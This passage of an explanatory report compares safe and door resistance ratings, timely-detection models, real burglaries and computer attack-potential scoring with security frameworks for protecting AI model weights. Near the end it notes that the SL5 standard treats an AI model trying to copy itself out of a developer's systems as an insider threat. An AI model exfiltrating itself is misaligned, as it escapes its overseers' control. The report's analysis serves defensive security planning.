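That figure looks slightly too high, however, because it exceeds the 0.9 probability that an alarm gets through. EASI assumes that each sensor's alarm gets through or fails independently of the others. If all the alarms share one radio link, an outage blocks the door's alarm as well as the camera's, so no arrangement of sensors can raise the result above 0.9.

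### How much margin to leave

The Department of Defense handbook says that total delay, counted from the first detection, should generally equal the guards' response time (Department of Defense). If both times vary as EASI assumes and their averages are equal, the guards arrive too late half the time, so an owner who wants better odds needs an average delay longer than the average response time.

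Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise with solutions, shows how large the margin between delay and response time may have to be. An intruder wants to blow up plutonium in a reactor building. Guards take an average of 146 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 44. At the critical detection point, just outside the building, the intruder has an average of 164 seconds of work left. Despite this 18-second margin, the EASI model gives the guards only a 0.54 probability of interrupting the intruder.

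The standard deviation of that margin is about 51 seconds, so guards alerted at this point would still arrive too late about a third of the time. For them to arrive in time in 95% of cases, the formula requires a margin of about 1.7 standard deviations, or almost 90 seconds. The intruder would need nearly four minutes of work left, rather than the two and a half minutes based on the average response time alone.

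In the exercise, cutting the average response time to 90 seconds raises the probability to 0.88. Also adding two minutes of delay at the plutonium raises it to 0.99. After both changes, another sensor on the inner fence makes no visible difference, so money spent on it would be largely wasted.

EASI's results are only as accurate as the numbers the user enters, and a safe's label supplies few of them. A TL-30 rating gives neither an average nor a standard deviation, and its 30 minutes leave out pauses that would also give the guards time. Sandia researchers Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson criticise the traditional practice of adding up task times with little regard for uncertainty or for the loss of efficiency when people do several hard tasks in a row. EASI addresses the uncertainty but treats each task as independent, so it doesn't account for fatigue from the first door slowing an intruder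 at the second.

EASI also covers only one path at a time, so the user has to repeat the calculation for other paths, including any that avoid the strongest door. An intruder who knows the site may prefer a slow path with late detection to a quick one with early detection. Sandia's course slides advise designers to assume he will stay hidden until a sensor detects him and then switch to force.

Bennett and Sasser allow the response to be any measure, not just a guard, that can hold the attacker up until someone can deal with him. On a computer network, the response could be a system that cuts a connection, and a cap on outgoing data could provide the delay. *Innovation in Radiological Security, Part 1 of 2*, a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes timely detection as a common way to evaluate both digital and physical security. The security writer Winn Schwartau similarly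 says that a computer's protection must last longer than detection and reaction together (Schwartau).

### Response times for classified documents

The US rules for storing classified documents don't require agencies to calculate any of this. eCFR's *§ 2001.43 Storage*, the federal regulation, instead pairs types of storage with regular checks or a maximum response time. *Open storage* means keeping documents in a secure room without locking them in a container. *Security-in-depth* means layers of other controls around the area, such as guards and access checks.

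| Storage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| GSA-approved container | One of: a check every 2 hours; an alarm with a response within 15 minutes; security-in-depth and a lock meeting FF-L-2740 | No added control |
| Open storage with security-in-depth | Alarm with a response within 15 minutes | Check every 4 hours, or alarm with a response within 30 minutes |
| Open storage without security-in-depth | Alarm with a response within 5 minutes | Not allowed |

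Confidential documents, the lowest of the three levels, need no added control. The rules broadly follow the logic of timely detection by requiring a faster response for a room with fewer layers around it. But they don't guarantee that guards will arrive in time.

If the alarm sounds when intruders reach the cabinet, a 15-minute response may be far too slow to stop forced entry, since two people might break into a Class 5 cabinet in five minutes. A 15-minute response fits covert entry better. Class 5 and Class 6 cabinets both resist covert entry for 30 man-minutes, or 15 minutes for two people. The regulation includes no reason for the 15-minute figure, so the match may be a coincidence.

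Checks at intervals are much weaker than an alarm. If a covert entry takes two people 15 minutes and they start at a random moment, a check made every two hours has a one-in-eight chance of falling during the attack. If they know the schedule and start just after a check, they will finish before the next one. A check is certain to interrupt them only if the cabinet can resist them for the full two hours. The cabinet meets that standard against surreptitious entry, which would take two people ten hours.

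STIG Viewer's *V 245804* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department checklist, says that checking secure rooms every four hours may be adequate if a risk assessment supports it. It also says that such checks can't match an alarm's immediate detection and response. A check may still reveal a past break-in, because eCFR's *§ 2001.53 Open storage areas* requires these rooms to be built so that unauthorised penetration leaves visible evidence.

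Malaysia instead chooses containers by their strength. In an annex to its version of EN 1143-1, the Department of Standards Malaysia recommends safes of grades IV and V for secret documents and grade V or higher for top secret ones. The grades mainly measure resistance to forced entry, so a higher grade adds more protection against thieves than against spies.

### How much insurers will cover

Insurers start from the value of the contents. VdS, a German testing body, is a subsidiary of the insurers' association GDV, according to VdS's *Minimise insurance risks*. VdS's *Protect your valuables* recommends limits for safes in private homes, and these limits double if the owner has an approved alarm.

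The Malaysian annex reprints British limits from the ECB-S mark's website. It lists them as 9.00 to 219.00 euros, which must mean thousands. On that reading, its limit for grade III is 51,000 euros, and *Cash Rating €50,000*, a page by the retailer Allsafes, gives about the same figure. The last column below comes from the safe vendor Nauta.

| Grade | VdS, no alarm (€) | VdS, with alarm (€) | British limits in the Malaysian annex (€) | Nauta, cash (€) |
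|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (N at VdS) | 40,000 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| I | 65,000 | 130,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| II | 100,000 | 200,000 | 26,000 | 25,000 |
| III | 200,000 | 400,000 | 51,000 | 45,000 |
| IV | 400,000 | 800,000 | 88,000 | 75,000 |

The limits differ too much for the strength of the safe to explain them. A grade IV safe has passed the same European test everywhere, but the German limit without an alarm is more than five times Nauta's. Part of the gap may come from what the limits cover. Nauta allows twice as much for valuables as for cash, while Allsafes says that most safes' valuables rating is ten times the cash rating. Wertheim, a safe maker, also notes that a safe in a private household can have a higher limit than the same model in a business. Its *Certificates Security Classes* (2025) gives two limits for a grade IV safe without an alarm, €400,000 and €150,000, and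 the lower one is presumably for businesses.

Doubling the limit for an alarm reflects the fact that detection and delay work together, but it is crude. A grade I safe with the minimum score of 50 RU would last about two minutes against the building hammer and chisel from the EN 1143-1 example, and a grade IV safe with 180 RU would last about 15. If police arrive ten minutes after the burglar starts, the alarm can save the contents of the grade IV safe but not those of the grade I safe, yet VdS doubles the limit for both. Its table also doesn't account for how far the house is from a police station.

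For lighter security cabinets, VdS recommends limits of €5,000 or €30,000, depending on the class. An alarm doesn't raise these limits, probably because a burglar could empty such a cabinet before anyone came. VdS also warns that badly fitted alarm parts can weaken a safe or cause false alarms, so an owner who wants the higher limit that an alarm allows should buy a safe designed to take one.

An insurer can accept crude limits because it doesn't need to stop every theft. It compensates customers for their losses and only needs total claims across thousands of them to stay affordable. Someone guarding something money can't replace has more reason to compare the delay a barrier provides with the response time at their own site.

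### A time rating without an alarm

Suppose a warehouse closes at six on Friday evening and opens at eight on Monday morning. Nobody visits for 62 hours, and the TL-30 safe in the office has no alarm. A burglar who needs ten times the rated 30 minutes would still finish in five hours. A TRTL-60X6 safe would force him to bring better equipment and work longer, but it probably wouldn't stop him either.

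A burglar still needs suitable tools, replacement discs or bits, enough skill to use them, and the nerve to make noise for hours to open a rated safe. Many burglars lack at least one of these and will look for an easier safe. It is hard to say how many, and Sandia's course slides call deterrence "impossible to measure". *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) summarizes Garcia's approach as giving deterrence little value for securing an asset. That view is sensible for a nuclear site, where one determined attacker is enough for a disaster, but a shopkeeper who mostly faces opportunists can reasonably put more weight on deterrence.

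A long enough delay can also work without an alarm if someone is certain to arrive. The barrier has to outlast the longest period when nobody is there, and whoever arrives has to notice the attack. An office that closes at six and opens at eight the next morning is empty for 14 hours. If two people need 10 hours to open a Class 5 or 6 cabinet without leaving a trace, they still have 4 hours to photograph the documents.

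## How well do laboratory times hold up in real burglaries?

Real burglars probably need longer than a laboratory to open the same safe, but the people who say so have published no figures on how much longer. The introduction to EN 1143-1 says that real attacks should take considerably longer than the test. ESSA says that a laboratory is usually several times faster than a burglar, because testers practise regularly, can study the drawings and have several tries. It cites no burglary in which anyone measured the difference.

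Part of the gap between laboratory and real burglary times comes from pauses, which laboratories don't count. In the invented UL log, a burglar exactly as good as the testers would need 50 minutes, almost 80% longer than the 28 that counted. The rest of ESSA's multiple has to come from differences in skill, equipment and nerve, which can't be measured without field data.

ESSA's reasons also assume a typical burglar, and the owner of something very valuable may face a more capable one. A former employee of the manufacturer may have seen the drawings, and a gang can buy the same model and practise on it. Either would come closer to the laboratory's time than a typical burglar would, so an owner who expects such people shouldn't rely on a burglary taking longer than the test.

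### Why burglary times are hard to collect

The Crime Prevention Website, which advises householders, says that police receive very few reports of break-ins to safes with an insurers' cash rating, mainly because burglars want to get out of the house quickly. If so, most rated safes never undergo a serious attack, and their good record is weak evidence of how long they would withstand one. In *T2 certification*, an article for the safe maker Chubbsafes, Brookes also writes that there is no evidence of anyone compromising certified products, but no one seems to be looking for such evidence systematically.

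To compare times from real burglaries with a rating, a researcher would need to know the model of the safe, the tools, when the attack started and how much of the time the burglar spent working. The damage may reveal the tools. An alarm log may show when the attack started, but without an alarm there is often no record of it.

Averaging only the successful burglaries can also underestimate how long a safe resists attack, because it leaves out slow burglars who were interrupted. Suppose five burglars could open a model of safe in 20 minutes and five others would need an hour, so the average is 40 minutes. If police always arrive after 30 minutes, only the five fast burglars succeed, and the average for successful burglaries is 20 minutes. The data should also include the five interrupted attacks, recorded as ones that would have taken more than 30 minutes. Insurers mostly hear about losses,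 so their files would probably have this bias.

Without such data, the laboratory's time is the best planning figure an owner has. Multiplying it by three because burglars are slower than the laboratory's testers would be a guess, and using that guess to justify a slower response would be dangerous.

### Would another laboratory get the same result?

A small difference between two testing teams can change a safe's grade. Suppose a team breaks into a safe with a building hammer and one chisel in 16 minutes. Under the EN 1143-1 formula, the attack scores 16 × 10 + 25 + 4 = 189 resistance units, which meets the grade IV threshold for complete access. A slightly better team needs 15 minutes, which lowers the score to 179 and the safe to grade III. Any scheme with fixed thresholds has such borderline cases, and a buyer loses little if a grade IV safe is really a very good grade III.

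Some real disagreements were much larger. *How safe is a safe?*, a set of slides from about 2011 by the British safe specialist Mike Palmer Consultancy, quotes an open letter from Eurosafe, an association of safe makers. Eurosafe, ESSA and a Swedish certification body had asked a laboratory, SSF Testing, to attack two safes, one certified as grade III and the other as grade V. SSF Testing found that the grade III safe was at most grade I and the grade V safe at most grade II.

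To miss grade III, the supposed grade V safe must have scored below 80 units for partial access or below 120 for complete access. Grade V requires 180 and 270, so the safe fell short by more than half on at least one measure. If the weak result was for complete access with a building hammer and a chisel, the testers got in after about nine minutes instead of the 24 that grade V implies. According to the letter, the testers hadn't been able to study the design or plan the best attack, and a full test would probably have produced even lower scores.

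Two safes are a tiny sample, and Eurosafe had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its members were losing business to cheaper safes from eastern Europe, and the certifier of both safes was outside the European Fire and Security Group (EFSG), the network that Eurosafe's allies trusted. The results could also mean either that the first laboratory attacked clumsily or that the manufacturer sold safes weaker than the samples it sent for testing. Retesting a shop-bought safe can't distinguish between these explanations.

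Insurers still took the letter seriously. Aviva told its surveyors to lower the ratings of safes that EFSG laboratories had not tested, taking two grades off those rated II or above and one grade off those rated 0 or I. The Association of Insurance Surveyors suggested lowering them by one or two grades or giving them no rating at all, and later set up a list of approved safes based on who had issued the certificate. For these insurers, the value of a grade V certificate came to depend on which laboratory had tested the safe.

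The audits and joint tests mentioned earlier should prevent such disagreements. An article in s+s report (2010), a German loss-prevention magazine, quotes EN 1143-1 as requiring them too, along with accreditation. *Comparability of Testing and Certification in Europe* (2018), an announcement by the European Certification Body (ECB), describes a joint test in which the laboratories Istituto Giordano and Applus+ carried out full type tests on products already certified on the basis of a third laboratory's work. The comparison covered the planning and paperwork as well as the attacks.

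ECB called this a successful first step but published no scores in the announcement, so a buyer can't tell from it how closely the three laboratories agreed. It proposed further comparisons open to any laboratory on equal terms, instead of having "accepted" laboratories check "unknown" ones. It also wanted to check whether laboratories interpret the standard differently. That seems right, because two equally skilled teams can reach different grades if one thinks the rules forbid the attack that works.

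Some safes are certified without an attack test. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Be careful when buying a safe*, ESSA's Falko Adomat complains that certification bodies have sometimes approved safes from drawings alone, and that some manufacturers have written their own certificates. This is legal in many countries.

### The British objection to the door standards

Britain's committee on windows and doors made the same complaint about the European door standards. When CEN revised EN 1627, 1628, 1629 and 1630 in 2021, the committee voted against all four and appealed against their ratification. The foreword to BSI's edition of EN 1630 gives the neglect of attacks on locks as one reason. The committee was also "firm in the belief" that the tests lacked repeatability and reproducibility, meaning that a repeat test might give a different result, whether in the same laboratory or another one.

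CEN published the standards anyway, and its rules obliged BSI to do the same in June 2022. BSI included a warning that the concerns remained. In the foreword, BSI directs users to PAS 24:2022, a British standard that it says has stricter security requirements. Building regulations in England, Wales and Scotland base their security requirement for doors and windows on PAS 24 and alternatives to it, so the disagreement affects what builders there install.

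EN 1630 at least partly answers both points. Locks and cylinders already have to meet requirements in EN 1627, so EN 1630 does not test them again and limits the attack methods and times accordingly. The 2021 edition also added an annex on pulling the plug, the part that turns with the key, out of a lock cylinder. CEN argues that describing how testers should use each tool makes results more reproducible.

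The British have the stronger argument about locks. Testing the lock and the door separately can miss a weakness in the way they fit together. For example, a cylinder can do well on a test bench and still stick out far enough from a particular door for a burglar to grip and break it. The annex on plug extraction partly addresses this problem, but it covers only one method of attack.

Their argument about reproducibility is harder to judge, because the foreword includes no results from different laboratories. It also applies better to EN 1630, which relies on people with crowbars, than to EN 1628 and EN 1629, which use machines to load or strike the product. Machine tests are more repeatable, but ESSA says that laboratories often add local requirements to them, which makes certificates from different places less comparable.

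### Tests that arrive after the attack

A rating can be accurate for every tool on the test list and still be a poor guide to attacks with other tools. By 2012, criminals in several European countries had been blowing up cash machines with gas, but EN 1143-1 had no gas test for cash-machine safes until that year's edition, according to DIN's entry for it. A bank that had bought a high-grade safe a few years earlier had a certificate for its resistance to drills, hammers and torches, but no evidence of whether it would withstand gas.

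The same edition changed the test with solid explosives. Previously, a safe passed if testers still had to do enough work after the blast to gain complete access. Now the requirement is based on the work needed to gain partial access. An older safe with the letters EX could have met the requirement even if the explosion made it easy to reach in and take the money. An owner who compares two EX safes needs to know which edition the laboratory used for each.

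Familiar tools also improve. Brookes writes that testers used to be limited to 800-watt disc cutters, while the optional T2 list of 2019 allows 1,350 watts. T2 also includes carbide-tipped hole cutters and circular saws that anyone can buy in a DIY shop and that burglars could already use before 2019.

The next revision may add a test for an attack method before that method becomes widespread. BSI says in its notice of the proposal that attacks with hydraulic tools have become more common, though they are not yet the main type, and that the working group should have a test ready before they increase further. The contents list of the July 2026 draft, DIN's *Wertbehältnisse* (2026), includes a separate hydraulic test and a new designation, HYD. But the new test won't strengthen the safes that people already own, many of which will stay in use for decades.

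### Hatton Garden

Burglars can also avoid the rated part. Over the Easter weekend of 2015, a gang broke into the underground vault of a safe deposit company in Hatton Garden, London's jewellery district. They left the vault door alone and used a diamond core drill to cut three overlapping holes through a concrete wall about half a metre thick. The opening was roughly 45 cm wide and 25 cm high, or about 174 square inches, almost twice the 96 square inches that count as entry in UL's vault test.

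The door's resistance made no difference because the burglars came through the wall. Under EN 1143-1, an owner who anticipates this can buy a complete strongroom with a grade for its walls, and at grade VIII or above can ask for the separate core-drilling test.

The gang's worst delay came from a heavy, unrated cabinet of deposit boxes behind the hole. Their hydraulic ram broke on the first night before they could push the cabinet over. They returned on the Saturday night with another ram and emptied more than 70 boxes.

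The alarm had gone off shortly after midnight on the Friday. A security guard came, looked at the building from outside and left. The Metropolitan Police graded the call as needing no response and later admitted that its staff had not followed procedure. The burglars made their final escape more than two days after the alarm. Almost anyone who went inside during that time would have found a hole in the wall, and possibly the burglars. Concrete that took an extra hour to drill through would have helped very little by comparison.

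### When the lock fails

In 2025, Omo and Rowley demonstrated two techniques that bypass a safe's rated barrier by attacking its Securam Prologic lock. Several manufacturers fit these locks, so safes with different walls and time ratings had the same weakness. A burglar has to learn to drill each model separately, but one who learns how to get the code from a lock can open every safe that uses it.

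Securam's chief executive, Chunlei Zhou, said in a statement to *Wired* that the vulnerabilities were already well known in the industry, that exploiting them took specialised knowledge, skills and equipment, and that no customer had reported a safe opened this way. The company planned to fix the problem in new locks but not in those already sold, so an owner who wanted the fix would have to buy another lock.

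The point about equipment doesn't apply to the technique that, according to Omo, requires no special hardware. Securam could be right that nobody has used the techniques in a theft, but the lack of customer reports is weak evidence for that. A thief who enters a valid code leaves no damage, and an owner who finds his safe locked but empty may well suspect an employee.

Locks connected to a network could add similar weaknesses. A separate European standard, EN 17646, covers these locks, but according to BSI's notice, EN 1143-1 doesn't yet include it.

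### Thirty seconds at the Louvre

On the morning of 19 October 2025, thieves stole eight pieces of the French crown jewels from the Louvre in Paris. They parked a truck with a furniture lift beside the museum at about 9:30, rode up to a first-floor balcony, and cut through a window of the Apollo Gallery at about 9:34. They opened two display cases with disc cutters and were gone by about 9:38.

Noël Corbin, head of the French culture ministry's inspectorate, presented the findings of its investigation to the Senate that December. He said the thieves escaped about 30 seconds before guards or police could have stopped them. The window and display cases together had therefore delayed the thieves almost long enough. If cutting open each case had taken 15 seconds longer, the responders might have arrived in time.

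Earlier detection would have helped far more. If the responders were half a minute too late, they arrived roughly four and a half minutes after the thieves broke in at the window. Before that, the thieves had spent about four minutes outside with the lift, in view of a camera, but the control room had too few screens for staff to watch every picture live. Nobody called up that camera until the thieves were leaving.

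| First detection | Time left to the thieves (minutes) | Response (minutes) | Margin (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at the window | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Arrival of the lift | 8 | 4.5 | +3.5 |

The table assumes the response would have taken equally long in both cases. This is optimistic, because a broken window is an obvious emergency, while a lift truck beside a museum looks like building work and someone would have had to check. Even if the check had taken two minutes, the responders would have arrived before the thieves left.

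Museum staff were much closer than the police but couldn't end the attack. The thieves had power tools and threatened the guards. The guards' instructions were to protect visitors and raise the alarm, and they got people out of the gallery.

The inquiry also found that the museum had known about the route. In 2019, security experts from the jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels had examined the gallery and identified the balcony as a weak point that someone could reach with a lift.

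## Which rules for computers and AI developers already measure attacker effort?

Laboratories already score how much effort it takes to attack smart cards, payment terminals and some other computer products. The rules for AI developers mostly list controls. Some also describe an attacker, but none of the rules discussed below requires anyone to measure how hard a theft would be.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has the best-developed scoring method. A laboratory looks for ways to break a product and gives each attack a score called its *attack potential*. The rules are in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). ISO publishes the same content as ISO/IEC 18045:2022, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

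### Five factors

The evaluator adds up points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
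| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Restricted knowledge is what the manufacturer shares with other firms under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few individuals have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs, and it counts as difficult if the attacker needs at least a month with the product or at least a hundred samples of it.

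An attack doesn't count if the attacker can't get enough access to carry it out, regardless of its points for other factors. Common Criteria gives the example of an attack that takes two weeks against a key that the owner changes every week. Another is a site where regular patrols would find the attacker before he finished. The patrol case is close to the principle of timely detection, but patrols don't help if attackers can reach the product over a network.

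### Guessing a PIN

The method's own example is a computer terminal where users log in with a PIN of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and sequences such as 7654 aren't allowed, which leaves 5,026 four-digit PINs. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but an attacker can avoid this by making only five guesses every five minutes. On average he needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours at that rate.

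| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, since nobody controls access to the terminals | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 1 |

A product needs at least ten points to pass at any level, so this one fails. The access in the example is also "easy", which would add a point according to the table, but the product would still fail.

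Suppose the owner now requires six digits. There are then about 151,000 possible numbers, and the average attack takes 52 days, 30 times as long as before. The score rises only to 7, and the product still fails. If the owner also supervises the terminals, so that 52 days of guessing becomes difficult, the attack gets another ten points and the product passes at one of the middle levels.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

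The smart-card industry uses a different table, set out in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It gives separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it on another card. The figures below come from version 2, which was not yet legally binding when ENISA published it.

| Factor | Level | Finding | Repeating |
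|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive (certain teams only) | 4 | 3 |
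| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (a few people only) | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples needed | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several kinds of bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
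| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

The last factor covers samples that make testing easier, such as those whose secret keys the laboratory already knows. Equipment counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that, though evaluators also consider how easy it is to obtain.

A bank that issues smart cards needs to know how much effort an attack will take once someone has published instructions for it. ENISA therefore assumes that a different person repeats the attack, using a script from whoever found it. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know. Repeating an attack can take much less skill than finding it, as with the Securam safe locks.

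In training slides, Thiebeauld (2015) scored an attack that extracts an encryption key from a secure chip. His points match the 2025 table.

| Factor | Finding | Points | Repeating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month | 3 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical | 6 | Public | 0 |
| Samples needed | Under 10 | 0 | Under 10 | 0 |
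| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 17 | | 9 |

The attack scores 26 points in total, but only nine are for repeating it. Once an expert has worked out the attack, someone who is proficient but not an expert can repeat it in a day with the right equipment.

The general and smart-card methods also use different thresholds. A product's result depends on the lowest-scoring attack that succeeds.

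| Product resists attackers with attack potential | General method | Smart-card method |
|---|---|---|
| None of the levels | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more |

With 26 points, the chip is resistant to Moderate attackers. In the general table, the same attack would get about 25 points, which would be enough for High. It would get 4 points for a month's work, 6 for an expert, 11 for critical knowledge and 4 for specialised equipment. A buyer who sees only "High" on a certificate therefore needs to know which table the laboratory used.

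Repeating an attack earns no points if the first attack revealed a master key that all the cards share. Model weights are like that key, since a thief who succeeds once has the whole model. A score for an AI developer's defences would therefore have to come mainly from the effort needed for the first theft. The effort needed to repeat it would still matter to other developers with the same hardware or software.

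### How much of the score comes from a test

ENISA expects testing of a new chip for the highest level to take about three man-months, depending on its complexity. Evaluators don't always carry out the whole attack. If they extract part of a key, they can estimate how long the rest would take. They also often estimate the effort of repeating an attack. The developer may challenge the points, and if the developer and evaluators can't agree, the certification body decides.

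A smart-card score is therefore measured less directly than a TL-30 rating, but it can cover attacks that would take longer than the evaluation. ENISA allows the points for more than four months only if measurements, rather than intuition, show how the time scales.

Another European method, CEN-CENELEC's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), sets the evaluators' workload in advance. That time covers the whole evaluation, including document review, so unlike a safe that passes a 30-minute test, a product that passes hasn't necessarily resisted attack for the full time.

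### Thresholds for payment terminals

The payment card industry's PCI PTS POI rules set minimum scores for terminals where customers enter a PIN. According to a comparison of versions 4 and 5 by Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, requirement D1 of version 5 set minimums of 26 and 13 points for a new class of secure card reader called SCRP, and 20 and 10 for other classes. In the industry's wording of such requirements, the first number is the minimum total for both phases of an attack, and the second is the minimum from repeating the attack.

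Because of the second number, a manufacturer can't rely on an attack being hard to discover. If PCI scored Thiebeauld's example the same way he did, the chip would reach the total of 26 but fail, because repeating the attack earns only nine points. PCI has its own point tables, though, so its 26 isn't equivalent to a smart card's. The rules have changed since version 5, and the PCI Security Standards Council published version 6.1 of its *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* in 2022.

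### Points and resistance units

Like the resistance units of EN 1143-1, these scores combine time with other kinds of effort. Both systems rate a product by the successful attack that takes the least effort. Committees chose the numbers in each, and Common Criteria says that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for some technologies.

The biggest difference is in how they count time. EN 1143-1 multiplies every minute by a coefficient, so an attack that takes 30 times as long gets 30 times as many units for time. In the PIN example, the same increase added only six points. The general method's scale also stops at six months, so a product that would take seven months to break gets the same points for time as one that would take ten years. No attack can score more than 57 points in total.

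Safe testers receive the drawings, so a safe's score doesn't depend on keeping them secret, but a chip can get points because an attacker would need confidential design information. If that information leaks, the attack on Thiebeauld's chip loses 6 of its 26 points, and the chip drops from Moderate to Basic although nobody has changed it. Former employees may already have such information. An AI developer that got points for keeping its network design secret would have the same problem.

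### Attacks over a network

In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) argues that the smart-card method is a poor fit for many connected devices. He chairs a group on attack methods at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and devices. He says that because few other accepted methods exist, people use it in places its designers never intended.

The method concentrates on physical attacks, whereas owners of connected devices worry more about remote ones. The number of samples an attacker destroys, for example, hardly matters in an attack over the internet. Manufacturers can also patch connected devices regularly, so a score from last year may describe software that is no longer running. The method also doesn't properly account for attacks that combine several weaknesses. Common Criteria acknowledges a similar problem, which is that one weakness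 may make another easier to exploit.

O'Donoghue's group is working on better ratings for software attacks. It is considering whether the ratings should include conditions such as a victim having to open a file, and it lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an attack takes. All these problems would also affect a score for an AI developer, whose weights sit on a large network that changes every day.

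### RAND's five attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, contains the most widely used description of who might steal model weights. It defines five classes of operation by the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
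| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes also differ in how skilled the attackers are and what they have before they start. An OC5 operation, for instance, has a state's infrastructure and experts who are years ahead of public knowledge.

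RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to its five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop most OC3 operations, one at SL4 most OC4 operations, and so on. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes the levels as thresholds with benchmarks for reaching them. The benchmarks are largely lists of controls.

RAND specifies the attacker, as LPS 1175 and EN 1627 do, and in some ways does it better. Separate figures for people, time and money are more informative to a developer than a phrase such as "sophisticated attacker". But RAND groups the figures into five fixed combinations, as the old LPS 1175 did, so no class covers two very skilled people with a small budget and a year to work.

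The figures are expert judgements that RAND based on interviews and known attacks. Nobody tested whether an SL3 developer could stop ten professionals with $1 million and several months. Such a test would be expensive but conceivable. An OC4 operation takes about 100 person-years, 400 times the three man-months that ENISA expects for a new chip, so no laboratory is likely to run one in full. The figures for SL4 and SL5 will probably always depend partly on extrapolation.

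The Common Criteria points wouldn't help much to distinguish the most capable attackers either. OC4 and OC5 attackers have more than six months and experts in several fields, so both would get the maximum points for time and expertise.

### What the rules for AI developers name

In the EU, developers of the most capable models can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. In their security goal, signatories name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code also lists measures, such as encrypting stored weights and restricting access to them, but a developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

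The companies' own frameworks differ in how clearly they describe an attacker. Anthropic named the groups that its ASL-3 security standard should stop in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including criminal hackers, corporate spies and state programmes using untargeted methods. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the older text is useful mainly as an example of an openly stated exclusion.

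OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires security controls for models with "High" capability and lists types of control, such as access management and layered defences. It doesn't specify how well-resourced an attacker the controls should stop. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 refers to RAND's security levels. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

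*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that could "plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. Its first revision has 43 controls in ten families and builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan these years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as a kind of insider.

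According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the standard comes from a task force with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies. That makes it more likely that companies can follow it. But the standard isn't law, and the word "plausibly" leaves a lot of room for optimistic judgments.

| Document | Controls | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
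| EU code of practice, 2025 | Lists measures and allows equivalents | The developer chooses, but must include insiders and outsiders without state backing |
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 version | Criteria for ASL-3 | Named groups, with stated exclusions |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 version | Types of control | No stated resources |
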